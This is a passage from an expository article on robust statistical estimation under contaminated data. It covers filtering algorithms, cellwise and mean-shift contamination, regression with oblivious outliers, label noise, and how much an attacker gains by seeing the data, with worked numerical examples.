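For example, suppose a million reports each cover 10,000 quantities, and 100,000 of the reports are bad and lie exactly 5σ above the truth in one direction. The mean in that direction is 0.5σ too high and the variance is 3.15σ². With clean data, chance alone would raise the largest variance to only about 1.2σ², so the filter goes on to step 5. If it removes every report more than 3σ from the mean along that direction, it removes all the bad reports and about 5,800 clean ones. The error in that direction drops from 0.5σ to about 0.02σ.

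The three-standard-deviation rule would have kept all the bad reports here. They raised the computed standard deviation to 1.77σ, which puts the cutoff at 5.31σ, and they are only 4.5σ from the computed mean. The filter does better because it compares the variance with a value of σ that the receiver already knows.

In less convenient cases, the filter needs a carefully chosen cut-off. For normal data, it finds a distance beyond which there are several times more reports than expected, and removes all reports further out. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that such a distance exists whenever the variance is too large and ε is small enough, and that fewer than a third of the removed reports are clean, so each round leaves the data cleaner.

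If the receiver knows only that the variance of the clean reports is limited, it can't predict how many extreme reports to expect. The filter can instead remove each report with probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean in the suspicious direction. On average, this removes at least as many bad reports as clean ones. Another option is to reduce each report's weight by a fraction proportional to that squared distance. Diakonikolas and Kane note that reweighting may need as many rounds as there are bad reports, while random removal typically finishes in a few rounds on real data.

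The filter doesn't need to find every bad report. In the example, 100,000 bad reports, each 100σ from the truth in a random direction, would look just like clean ones and would move the mean by only about 0.03σ. The filter removes some clean reports and leaves in many harmless bad ones, so the reports it removes are not a reliable list of the bad ones.

### What the filter guarantees

The filter's accuracy depends on what the receiver can assume about clean data. The table gives the two main guarantees under strong contamination, where the attacker sees all the clean reports before replacing some of them. The examples omit the theorems' constant factors, so they show how the error changes with ε rather than its exact size.

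| Clean data | Order of the error | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | Order of reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with known covariance | ε√(log(1/ε)) × σ | 0.15σ | 0.021σ | 0.0026σ | d/ε² |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | √ε × σ | 0.32σ | 0.10σ | 0.032σ | d/ε |

Logarithmic factors can increase the number of reports needed. Neither error grows with d.

The factor √(log(1/ε)) for normal data comes from the attacker's ability to delete clean reports. Deleting the highest 10% in some direction lowers the mean by about 0.2σ and leaves no suspicious values behind. An estimator with unlimited computing time could achieve an error of order εσ, and a fast one could do the same if the attacker can only add reports. Against strong contamination, Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that a broad class of algorithms, those that use the data only through averages, would need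 more than polynomial time to remove the extra factor.

When the receiver knows only a limit on the variance, it can't reduce the error below order √ε × σ, even with unlimited computing time. Suppose 1% of reports are 10σ above the rest in some direction. They contribute about σ² to the variance, which is consistent with the assumed limit. They could be rare but genuine values, in which case the mean should include them, or they could be false. The two possible means differ by 0.1σ, which is √ε × σ for ε = 0.01.

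The filter also depends on knowing how large the variance should be. If clean data are normal but their covariance is unknown, an algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues estimates the covariance too, and its error is still close to order ε, measured relative to the spread in each direction. But it needs about d²/ε² reports. For 10,000 prices and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion reports, compared with a million if the covariance is known.

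Not knowing ε is less of a problem for the estimate than for a guaranteed margin of error, as is also true for a single quantity. For the estimate, the same 2016 paper suggests running the algorithm with a range of values for ε and then comparing the resulting candidates against further data. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* links the difficulty of computing a guaranteed margin of error to how much not knowing ε worsens it.

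### The best current bounds

The best recent algorithms keep the filter's central step but need less information in advance. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, analyse four methods that start by weighting all reports equally. In each round, the methods compute one top eigenvector and shift weight away from reports that are extreme in that direction. No report's weight may exceed 1/(n−k), where k is slightly more than the number of bad reports allowed for. The methods can therefore ignore about k reports but can't base the estimate on only a few.

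These methods adapt to how often clean data produce extreme values. If the average p-th power of the deviations is limited in every direction, contamination adds an error of order ε^(1−1/p). For ε = 0.01, ε^(1−1/p) is 0.1 when p = 2 and about 0.03 when p = 4. Earlier reweighting methods required p and the limit as inputs. The new ones achieve the best possible rate without either, provided that the covariance is known or the spread is the same in every direction.

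The random part of the error depends on the total variance of the quantities rather than on d itself. If most of the 10,000 prices hardly vary, those prices add little to this error.

For a general unknown covariance, the guarantee contains an extra term of order √ε times the largest standard deviation in any direction. Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that no fast algorithm that uses the data only through averages can improve on this term unless the number of reports grows at least as fast as d², which would mean something like 100 million reports for 10,000 prices. A receiver that doesn't know how its sources' errors vary and move together may have to accept the weaker guarantee even for well-behaved data.

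All four methods also require k/n to be below one third. Above that, this kind of reweighting can produce an answer arbitrarily far from the best one. Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in their experiments. In principle, estimation is possible for k/n up to one half.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle. The fastest method that Oliveira and colleagues cite, by Dong, Hopkins and Li, takes time roughly proportional to n × d, the size of the dataset. It is designed for clean data with limited variance, and it is less accurate than the new methods when extreme values are rarer.

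*Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) considers a related task: how closely an estimator can recover the average of the clean sample itself, whatever the attacker does to the sample. The best possible error is of order ε + √(εd/n), while the best known fast method achieves ε + √(ε√(d/n)). With a million reports of 10,000 quantities and ε = 0.01, those expressions give about 0.02 and 0.04. Whether a fast method can achieve the smaller error is an open question.

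### When most of the data are bad

None of these guarantees applies when at least half the reports are bad. Suppose only 30 of 100 systems are reliable. An attacker who controls the other 70 can use 60 of them to produce two false groups of 30 reports, each scattered like the clean reports but around a different centre. The receiver sees three equally convincing groups and can't tell from the data which one is right.

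List-decodable estimation returns a short list of candidate answers instead of one. If a fraction α of the reports is clean, at least one candidate is guaranteed to be close to the truth. The list must have room for about 1/α candidates, because the attacker can create that many convincing groups. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed algorithms of this kind that tolerate more than half the data being bad, according to the 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues. When the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the closest candidate is within about σ/√α of the truth, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For α = 0.3, σ/√α is about 1.8σ.

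The receiver needs information from outside the reports to choose from the list. A few prices it has checked itself may be enough, since it only has to decide between a handful of candidates.

If the bad reports are honest but imprecise, the receiver can get a single answer even when most of them are bad. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies sources whose reports are all normally distributed around the truth. A fraction α of the reports has a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and the rest can have any variance an adversary chooses. The receiver doesn't know which reports are which.

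Applying the best one-dimensional method separately to each of d quantities increases the error by a factor of √d. One algorithm avoids this by discarding reports far from a rough first estimate, averaging in directions where the remaining variance is low, and repeating this in the other directions. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error is √(d/(αn)) plus the error of the one-dimensional problem. Both terms go to zero as the number of reports, n, grows, even if α, the fraction that are precise, is only a tenth. This is possible because imprecise reports still centre on the truth, unlike an attacker's false groups.

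### The cause of an error plays no part

The filter and its successors use only the position of each report relative to the others. They therefore treat ten systems with the same conversion bug the same way as ten systems run by one attacker, if both groups send the same numbers. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) develops a practical version of the filter and aims to assume nothing about the outliers.

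Diakonikolas and Kane motivate the approach with both natural outliers in biological data and deliberate data poisoning. They report early improvements in genetic analysis and in machine learning under attack.

This neutrality is a drawback when an unusual group is correct. If 5% of the price reports come from a region where parts really are more expensive, they all differ from the rest in the same direction, and the filter may remove them as it would a coordinated attack. Removing them is right if the receiver is estimating the usual price elsewhere, but not if it is estimating an average over all regions.

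### Errors spread across records

The guarantees so far depend on how many reports are bad, and a report with one wrong price out of 10,000 counts the same as one in which every price is false. Diakonikolas and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that they address corruption of entire samples, unlike work in which errors affect random sets of coordinates (here, individual prices), as honest errors often do.

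Suppose a language model reads invoices and fills in a 20-field record for each. It gets each field wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a whole record is correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of the records contain an error. A method whose guarantee requires fewer than half the records to be bad therefore offers no guarantee, even though 95% of the individual values are correct and nobody has tampered with the data.

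If each record has 20 fields, the error rate per field has to stay below 3.4% for most records to be clean. The limit falls to 0.7% with 100 fields and 0.007% with 10,000. For methods that need fewer than a third of the records to be bad, the limit for 20 fields is 2%.

Even a perfect method for discarding flawed records would waste data. From 1,000 invoices, it would discard about 11,800 correct values to remove 1,000 wrong ones.

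Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009) modeled this problem in *Propagation of Outliers in Multivariate Data*. It is now called cellwise contamination because it affects single cells of a data table. In their model, each field shows its true value with probability 1−ε and an arbitrary value with probability ε. If all the fields of a record are always corrupted together, the result is Huber contamination of whole records, but if each field is corrupted independently, the errors are scattered as in the invoices.

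They showed that as the number of fields grows, lower rates of scattered error are enough to make a large class of standard robust estimators break down. These estimators treat combinations of fields the same way as single fields, and one wrong value spoils every combination that includes it. The filter also combines fields whenever it computes a report's position in some direction.

The median of each field, which did badly at the start of this section, works much better when errors are scattered. Each field has only 5% bad values, so with unlimited data its median is off by at most 0.066σ. The combined error over 20 fields is at most 0.30σ. If the fields are unrelated, no method can guarantee much better, because each field is then a separate one-dimensional problem. Scattered errors of this kind therefore make the growth with √d unavoidable, whereas the filter avoids it for bad records.

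Related fields make it possible to do better. In *Detecting Deviating Data Cells*, Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche (2018) predict each value from the other fields in its record, using relationships estimated robustly from the whole table. Their method flags values far from the prediction and leaves the rest of the record in use. On an invoice, for example, the net amount and the tax predict the total, so a total 100 times too large will stand out even if other invoices really are that large.

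Some data contain both scattered errors and records that are wrong throughout. *Robust estimation of multivariate location and scatter in the presence of cellwise and casewise contamination* (Agostinelli, Leung and colleagues, 2015) handles both in two steps. The method marks suspicious individual values as missing, then applies a robust estimator to the incomplete records to limit the influence of records that are still unusual as a whole. An attacker can make the first step less effective by changing a record's net amount, tax and total together so that they still agree.

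## What can be recovered when errors are random

Protecting against an attacker reduces accuracy even when there is no attacker. Under Huber contamination with a tenth of the reports bad, no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14σ, however many reports arrive. If the receiver can assume that some part of the corruption is random, it can often make its error arbitrarily small by collecting more data. In some problems this works even when nine out of ten values are wrong.

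### Removing a known spread

Suppose many thermometers measure the temperature of one room. Nine tenths are calibrated correctly, the others are each off by their own amount, and every reading has random noise from the same distribution. This is an example of mean-shift contamination. A receiver who knows that distribution can remove the noise's effect from the data as a whole, though not from any single reading.

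One way to do this is to wrap the readings around a unit circle. The receiver picks a frequency ω, places each reading x at the angle ωx (in radians), and averages the positions of the points. The average is an arrow from the centre of the circle. If every reading were exactly μ, the arrow would have length 1 and point at the angle ωμ. Jitter scatters the points, which shortens the arrow by a factor of e^(−ω²/2) when the jitter is normal with σ = 1. The wrong readings have the same jitter, so their contribution shrinks by the same factor, and the receiver can divide the whole average by it to undo the shrinkage.

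With ε = 0.1, the division leaves an arrow of length 0.9 in the right direction, plus an arrow of length at most 0.1 from the wrong readings. The short arrow can turn the long one by at most 0.11 radians, so it can shift the estimate of μ by at most 0.11/ω. The receiver can make this as small as it likes by raising ω. (Angles repeat after a full turn, but the median or the answer from a lower frequency shows which turn is right.)

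But e^(−ω²/2) is tiny when ω is large, so dividing by it magnifies the average's random noise of about 1/√n. The table shows roughly how many readings it takes to reduce the magnified noise to 0.1, the size of the wrong readings' arrow. The random error in the estimate is then about as large as the error in the second column. The last column is for jitter that follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak where the bell curve is rounded.

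| Frequency ω | Largest error from wrong readings | Readings needed, normal jitter | Readings needed, Laplace jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11σ | 270 | 230 |
| 2 | 0.056σ | 5,500 | 900 |
| 4 | 0.028σ | 890 million | 8,100 |
| 8 | 0.014σ | 6 × 10²⁹ | 110,000 |

For normal jitter, the number of readings needed to reach a target error τ grows like 2 to the power 1/τ², apart from a constant in the exponent, so halving τ quadruples the exponent. No method can avoid this growth, even for a single quantity. Enough readings can bring the error as close to zero as desired, but with normal jitter and a tenth of the readings wrong, a receiver can't expect to get it much below a few hundredths of σ in practice.

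Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, worked out the exact limits for one quantity and showed that estimators based on this kind of average attain them. With n readings, the number of wrong ones must be below half by much more than √n. With a million readings, up to about 490,000 could be wrong, but not 499,900. The receiver can estimate σ from the same data, but it needs to use the shape of the jitter. The median doesn't use that shape, so its error can stay at 0.14σ even under mean-shift contamination.

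### Many quantities and other kinds of jitter

If each report covers d quantities, applying the one-dimensional method direction by direction is again exponentially slow. In February 2025, Diakonikolas and colleagues published the first efficient algorithm. It starts from a rough estimate and measures how far reports lie from it in each direction, giving distant reports little weight and subtracting what jitter alone would contribute. On average, what remains can't be negative, so wrong reports can add to the total in a direction but can't cancel the clean reports' contribution. If the total in a direction is close to zero, the rough estimate must already be accurate in that direction. The algorithm sets those directions aside, which at least halves the number left, and repeats. When only about 1/τ² directions remain, the slow method is fast enough to handle them.

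Apart from smaller factors, the algorithm needs about d/τ² + 2^(O(1/τ²)) reports, where O(1/τ²) means at most a constant multiple of 1/τ². The number of quantities, d, appears only in the first term, so increasing it doesn't increase the exponential term. The algorithm tolerates contamination rates up to 0.49 and doesn't need the rate as an input.

In February 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues determined which other kinds of jitter allow consistent estimation. The answer depends on how fast the arrow shrinks as ω grows. Jitter with sharp features, such as a peak or an edge, shrinks it slowly. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many reports for Laplace jitter, but only about twice as many for jitter spread evenly over a fixed range. Some distributions shrink the arrow to exactly zero above a certain frequency, which leaves nothing to divide. Their example has a density proportional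 to (sin πx/πx)², a central hump two units wide with ripples on either side. With this jitter and a tenth of the reports bad, no amount of data brings the error below about 0.1 units.

Their general method searches exponentially many directions. Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, give a fast algorithm for Laplace jitter and other kinds that shrink the arrow slowly, including some with infinite variance. A related algorithm of theirs handles reports that fall into several groups, as when four versions of a program each have their own offset. It finds every group's centre and size, even when the groups overlap almost completely. With normal jitter, closely spaced groups can require far more data.

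Diakonikolas and colleagues study a still more favourable case, in which some sources are precise and others imprecise, but all centre on the truth. If a fraction α of n reports has a standard deviation of at most 1, the best possible error in estimating one quantity is of order α^(−2/3)/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million reports and α = 0.1, that is about 0.005. A receiver who knew which reports were precise would do only slightly better, at about 0.003.

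### Regression when most responses are wrong

Regression estimates how an outcome depends on several inputs. Suppose a receiver has a million invoices covering 100 kinds of part. Each invoice gives the net quantity of every part, counting returns as negative, but only one total price. The receiver wants the 100 unit prices, β₁ to β₁₀₀. The total on each invoice is

y = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + x₁₀₀β₁₀₀ + η,

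where the x's are the quantities and η is an error. The quantities are correct and vary like independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a fraction 1−ε of the invoices, η is at most 1 in either direction. In the rest it can be anything, but it has to be fixed without knowledge of the quantities. This makes the outliers oblivious.

For each part, the receiver can divide every total by that part's quantity and take the median of the results. An error of +500 raises the apparent price by 250 if two units were delivered and lowers it by 250 if two were returned. Both are equally likely because the error was set without regard to the quantity. The apparent prices from bad invoices therefore fall about evenly above and below the true price, and the median stays close to it. The receiver then repeats the procedure on fresh invoices, after subtracting from each total the amount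 predicted by the estimated prices.

The size of the remaining error follows from a rough calculation. By chance, the bad invoices split unevenly, by something like √n, or 1,000 out of a million. To make up for this, the median has to move past about 1,000 clean invoices. If ε = 0.9, there are 100,000 clean invoices within about one unit of the true price, so the median moves by about 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. In general, each price is off by about 1/((1−ε)√n), and a list of d prices is off by about

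√(d/((1−ε)²n)).

For d = 100, ε = 0.9 and n = 1,000,000, this is √(100/(0.01 × 1,000,000)) = 0.1.

d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, proved that an estimator based on the Huber loss achieves this error up to a constant factor, and that no method can do better by more than a constant. The Huber loss penalises small misses by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. The guarantee requires n to be at least a constant times d/(1−ε)², which is 10,000 times that constant in the example. The repeated medians are nearly as accurate and take time roughly proportional to n × d.

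Not knowing which invoices are good only about triples the error here. A receiver who could pick out the 100,000 clean ones would have an error of about √(100/100,000) = 0.03.

This doesn't contradict the limit of one half on the breakdown point. The prices are recoverable because the quantities vary at random and change sign. If every invoice also included the same handling fee, the quantities wouldn't balance out errors in the fee, and a majority of bad invoices could still make it impossible to recover.

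The same approach works when the receiver has many more candidate inputs but only a few matter. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* by d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues (2021) shows that k log d can then replace d in the data requirement, where d is the number of candidate inputs and k is the number that matter. If ten inputs out of 10,000 matter, the receiver needs about as much data as it would for 92 inputs that all matter. The paper also shows how to recover large tables in which a few patterns determine all the true entries. For a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns with a single pattern, the clean fraction has to be above roughly 3%. This result assumes that errors in different cells are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

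### The cost of computing quickly

If the clean totals have no rounding or jitter, a receiver with unlimited computing time needs only about d/(1−ε) invoices to recover d prices, where 1−ε is the fraction of invoices that are clean. The best known fast methods need about d/(1−ε)². For 100 prices and 1% clean invoices, that is 10,000 invoices versus a million, ignoring constant factors.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* that fast methods cannot avoid the square. They consider algorithms that use only averages of the data. To run fast, such an algorithm needs averages as precise as those from about √d/(1−ε)² invoices, or 100,000 in this example. They conjecture that the true requirement is about d/(1−ε)².

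In their hard case, the errors lie on a fine, evenly spaced grid and together closely follow a bell curve. A small share of the errors are exactly zero, which an exhaustive search could exploit, but averages look almost the same as they would with normally distributed errors. The advantage of exhaustive search disappears if the clean totals have some random noise of their own, because every method then needs about d/(1−ε)² invoices.

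### Random label flips

In classification, random errors also allow any accuracy. Suppose random classification noise flips a fraction ε of the "spam" and "not spam" marks in a training set of emails. A learner compares candidate rules by counting how often each one disagrees with the marks. If a rule's true error rate is e, it disagrees with a mark when the rule is wrong and the mark is right, or when the rule is right and the mark is wrong. The chance of this is

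e(1−ε) + (1−e)ε = ε + (1−2ε)e.

Random errors therefore multiply every rule's error rate by 1−2ε and then add ε, which shrinks the differences between scores but keeps the ranking the same. With ε = 0.3, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the marks, a rule with 5% errors disagrees with 32%, and a rule with 10% errors disagrees with 34%.

The learner needs more data to see the smaller differences. A bound that Diochnos sets out gives the number of examples that is enough when one of N candidate rules is perfect:

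2 ln(2N/δ) / (τ²(1−2ε)²),

where τ is the error rate the learner wants to stay below and δ is the chance of failure. For 1,000 candidate rules, a 5% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, it comes to about 8,500 examples if hardly any labels flip, 53,000 if 30% flip and 850,000 if 45% flip. Unlike a receiver facing Huber contamination, the learner can also estimate ε, since the perfect rule's disagreement rate approaches it.

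Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can still take too long. Diochnos gives the example of rules that require several features all to be present. Minimising disagreements is NP-hard for these rules, though other methods learn them efficiently when some labels are flipped at random.

### Who picks the examples

The same number of examples is enough even when the flips themselves aren't random. Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan that shows this for malicious classification noise, where chance determines which labels an adversary can access and the adversary decides whether to flip each one. This works because the adversary's choices amount to flipping every accessible label and then restoring some. Each restored label removes one disagreement between the perfect rule and the data, and at most one for any other rule, so the perfect rule still has the fewest disagreements.

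Under malicious noise, the adversary can also replace the email itself, which limits how accurate a learner can be. Suppose two rules agree on everything except newsletters, which make up one ninth of all email. One rule treats them as spam and the other doesn't. With ε = 0.1, the adversary gets access to 10% of the emails and replaces each with a wrongly marked newsletter. Correctly marked newsletters then make up 0.9 × 1/9 = 10% of the data, and wrongly marked ones also make up 10%, so the data look the same whichever rule is right. A learner that picks either rule risks an error rate of one ninth, which is ε/(1−ε).

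Under nasty noise, the adversary picks which examples to corrupt. If newsletters make up 20% of email, it can use its 10% to change the marks on half of them. The learner again can't tell which rule is right, and this time a wrong choice gives an error rate of 20%, or 2ε. Blanc and colleagues cite these as the best error rates that a deterministic rule can guarantee, for any set of candidate rules that meets mild conditions.

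| Corruption rate ε | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, or adversarial flips of randomly chosen labels | any accuracy | any accuracy | any accuracy | any accuracy |
| Malicious noise, ε/(1−ε) | 1.0% | 5.3% | 11.1% | 25% |
| Nasty noise, 2ε | 2% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

A randomised rule can do better. In the newsletter examples, tossing a coin for each one gets half of them wrong whichever rule is right, which halves the worst-case error.

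Like Sloan's adversary, the attacker in the newsletter example under nasty noise changes only labels, and no more of them, but can concentrate the changes on one kind of email. If chance had selected the labels, the attacker could have changed only about a tenth of those on newsletters, and correct labels would have outnumbered wrong ones by nine to one. Random selection of the examples protects the learner, whatever the motive of whoever changes them.

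### If the errors are not random

Methods that assume errors are random can do worse than ordinary robust methods when that assumption is false. For example, removing the spread from thermometer readings requires wrong readings to jitter like correct ones. Even without an attacker, a sensor can get stuck at one value, and then its readings don't jitter and its arrow doesn't shrink. At ω = 4, the arrow for the clean readings shrinks to about 0.0003 of its length. If just 0.03% of the readings are stuck at the same value, their arrow is about as long as the one for all the clean readings. If a few times as many are stuck, the estimate at that frequency mostly reflects the stuck sensors.

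Whether the errors are independent matters as much as the shape of their distribution. Kotekal and Gao describe a case in which all the scores in a large set of tests share a random component. If each clean score has standard deviation σ and any two have correlation ρ, their common centre shifts by a random amount with standard deviation √ρ × σ. A correlation of only 0.01 gives a typical shift of 0.1σ. More data make the estimate of the shifted centre more precise but don't reduce the shift.

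In the invoice example, the estimator can fail when the errors depend on the quantities. Suppose 90% of the invoices come from a program that still uses last year's prices. The mistake is honest, but the error on each invoice is the quantities multiplied by the price changes, so it isn't oblivious. Those invoices all fit last year's prices, so the estimator returns something close to last year's list. An attacker who sees the quantities can do the same with any prices it chooses. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer note that against such an adversary, the data determine a unique answer only if fewer than half the responses are bad, and the estimation error goes to zero only if the fraction of bad responses does too.

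If the flip rate varies between kinds of email but stays below one half for each, the perfect rule still has the fewest disagreements with the labels. However, a worse rule can have fewer disagreements than a better one. Suppose one rule errs on 4% of emails, all of a kind whose labels flip 45% of the time, and another errs on 2%, all of a kind whose labels flip 5% of the time. The mistakes add 0.4 percentage points to the first rule's disagreement rate and 1.8 to the second's, so the first rule looks better even though it errs twice as often. If the flip rate exceeds one half for some kind of email, another rule can have fewer disagreements than even the perfect rule. For example, if newsletters are 5% of email and a labelling model mislabels 60% of them, it corrupts only 3% of the labels, but the learner gets every newsletter wrong, for an error rate of 5%. This is an honest fault, but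 it does nearly as much damage as nasty noise, which could cause a 6% error rate by corrupting the same share of the data.

Evidence that nobody is attacking is therefore not enough to justify the assumption. The best evidence is knowing how the randomness arose. For example, a privacy program may flip each answer with a known probability, or the receiver may choose the inputs at random after the errors are fixed, as with a meter whose faults don't depend on what it measures. Otherwise, the receiver can recheck a random sample of each kind of data. Among 200 rechecked newsletters, a 60% flip rate would produce about 120 wrong labels, give or take 7. Such checks and other statistical tests can expose some violations, but they don't stop an attacker who can wait until the checks are over.

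For a single quantity, the receiver can also limit its error in case the wrong reports don't jitter like clean ones. If at most 10% of the reports are bad, the median is within 0.14σ of the truth, apart from random scatter, however the wrong reports jitter. The receiver can compute the more precise estimate, which assumes they jitter like clean ones, and if it is more than 0.14σ from the median, move it to the nearest value within that distance. This doesn't make the estimate less accurate when the assumption holds, because the truth is also within that distance of the median. If the assumption fails, the error is at most 0.28σ, twice the bound for the median alone.

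## Whether it matters that the attacker sees the data

A broken thermometer's error doesn't depend on what other thermometers report, but an attacker who sees the other reports first may choose false reports to fit them. How much this helps the attacker determines whether a receiver should keep its data secret, and whether it can trust methods proved safe only against oblivious corruption, which is chosen without seeing the data.

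Seeing the data helps an attacker very little when the goal is to corrupt an estimate of a mean. Suppose an oblivious adversary can move 10% of the probability from low values to high ones. With unlimited data, the median is then the point with 60% of clean reports below it, which is 0.25σ above the true mean. An adaptive adversary who looks at a large sample and replaces the lowest tenth with high values shifts the median by the same amount, apart from chance variation. Canonne and colleagues note that estimating d means to within τ takes on the order of d/τ² reports against either adversary, and that covariance estimation and linear regression appear to behave the same way.

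### Methods that an informed attacker can break

Some methods are much easier to manipulate if the attacker sees the data. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule that answers "yes" if the number of heads in a series of coin flips is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 fair flips, it answers "yes" about 1% of the time. An attacker who can alter 1% of the flips, but must choose the changes before seeing them, barely affects that rate. An attacker who sees the flips first can count the heads and get either answer by changing at most 50 flips.

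Nobody would use that rule, but *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) identifies a similar weakness in the Lasso, a standard regression method that picks out the few inputs that matter by setting the weights of the rest to zero. Suppose a hospital uses it to find which of many thousands of genes affect a disease, and an attacker wants to get an irrelevant gene onto the list by adding k false patient records. With enough genes, some irrelevant gene will almost always happen to track the disease closely enough in the sample for k records to push it onto the list. Every irrelevant gene is equally likely to be the vulnerable one, and a limit on the size of the values in each record prevents the attacker from promoting many genes at once.

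An informed attacker, who sees the data, can find the vulnerable gene, while an oblivious one, who knows only the distribution, has to guess which it is. Deng and colleagues prove that, for any k, there are problems in which the best oblivious attack succeeds, for example, at most 1% of the time and an informed one at least 99%.

### Running the method on a random subset

Blanc and Valiant prove that a simple precaution removes almost all of the informed attacker's advantage:

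1. Start with a method that needs n reports and works against an oblivious adversary.
2. Collect a larger number of reports, m. The adaptive adversary sees all of them and corrupts as many as its limits allow.
3. Pick n of the m reports at random, and run the method on those alone.

The guarantee covers any yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether an estimate is off by more than one degree. The highest probability of a "yes" that the adaptive adversary can achieve differs by at most δ from the highest that the matching oblivious adversary could achieve against the original method. The required m is of order

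n⁴(ln D)²/δ⁴,

where D is the largest number of values that a single report can end up with, including its true one. If the adversary can only delete reports or flip two-valued labels, D is 2.

The random subset contains about the same share of bad reports as the full data, so the method still has to tolerate them. But the attacker can no longer tailor them to the exact data the method will use. Suppose the coin rule runs on 10,000 flips picked at random from a million. Even if the attacker sets the exact number of heads in the million, the number in the subset varies by about 50 either way, so its remainder after division by 100 is again close to random. This works only if the attacker can't predict the subset, so the receiver has to pick it after the corruption or keep the choice secret.

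### Why the subset is enough

An oblivious adversary can't always imitate an adaptive one, so the theorem can't be proved by showing that it can. Blanc and Valiant give a simple example. Suppose an adversary may change up to half of a series of fair coin flips. If it sees them, it can change every flip that landed on the rarer side, so that the series is all heads or all tails, each with probability one half. Any two flips picked from the result then agree. An oblivious adversary can't arrange this while keeping the coin fair, because its flips are independent draws.

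However, the oblivious adversary could make every flip heads or every flip tails. Choosing between these two strategies at random gives exactly the same result as the adaptive attack. A random choice never does better on average than the better of the two strategies, so the adaptive adversary gains nothing.

The general proof shows that a random subset of adaptively corrupted data always looks, to within δ, like data corrupted by an oblivious adversary who picks its strategy at random. It relies on the pinning lemma, which guarantees that once the values of k randomly chosen reports are known, small groups of the remaining reports are close to independent. In the coin example, one flip reveals all the others, so no dependence remains.

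After k reports are fixed, the dependence left among n reports is of order n√(ln D/k), plus a smaller term, so k should be large. But increasing k can lead to distributions that no oblivious adversary could produce, which adds an error of order n√(k ln D/m). Keeping the first error below δ requires k to be about n² ln D/δ². Keeping the second below δ then requires m to be about n²k ln D/δ², which is n⁴(ln D)²/δ⁴.

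### The price in data

For a method that needs 100 labelled examples, with D = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 480 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. That is too many to be practical, so the theorem is mainly useful as a limit on how much an attacker can gain from seeing the data.

Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider a receiver who estimates how many users a service has from randomly drawn user numbers. Numbers repeat sooner when there are fewer users. With up to a million users, about 1,000 draws are enough against an oblivious adversary who deletes some of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats, so the receiver then needs on the order of a million draws. The required sample size grows from n to about n², so no general bound on the increase can have an exponent below 2.

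Many methods don't need subsampling. Blanc and colleagues (2022) prove that algorithms that use the data only through averages perform about as well against an adaptive adversary as against the matching oblivious one. To their knowledge, every statistical algorithm proved robust to adversarial noise by then could be written in this form. The coin rule can't be written this way because its answer depends on the exact count.

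When the receiver only has to choose between two known distributions, seeing the data helps the attacker about as much as controlling slightly more of it. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that the number of reports needed against an adaptive adversary, who sees the data and controls 5% of the reports, is at most a constant multiple of the number needed against an oblivious adversary who controls 5.5%. The same holds for any other margin above 5%, with a constant that depends on the margin. The best test caps each report's influence, and an oblivious adversary with slightly more reports can already push them from one cap to the other. The extra half a percentage point may still greatly increase the number of reports needed, which can be very sensitive to the share the adversary controls.

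### Testing whether a mean is zero

Canonne and colleagues found a natural task in which an informed attacker forces the receiver to collect more data. Suppose a receiver monitors d quantities, each with σ = 1, and wants to know whether their true means are all zero or the list of means has drifted at least τ from zero in Euclidean distance. The table gives the number of reports needed, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The example uses d = 1,000,000, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

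| Adversary | Order of reports needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | √d/τ² | 100,000 |
| Oblivious | the largest of √d/τ², dε³/τ⁴ and min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/τ^(8/3), dε/τ²) | 215,000 |
| Adaptive | the larger of √d/τ² and dε²/τ⁴ | 1,000,000 |

If the attacker sees the data, the receiver therefore needs almost five times as many reports. That is still far fewer than the 100 million needed to estimate the means to within τ.

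The basic test adds up all the reports and measures the length of the sum. Random scatter alone gives a squared length of about nd, and a drift of τ adds about τ²n². Suppose εn of the reports are bad. The attacker can shift each of them about one standard deviation towards the sum of the clean reports without making it stand out. That sum has a length of about √(nd), so the bad reports change the squared length by about εn√(nd). This equals τ²n² when n is dε²/τ⁴, so the receiver needs at least about that many reports to tell a real drift from an attack.

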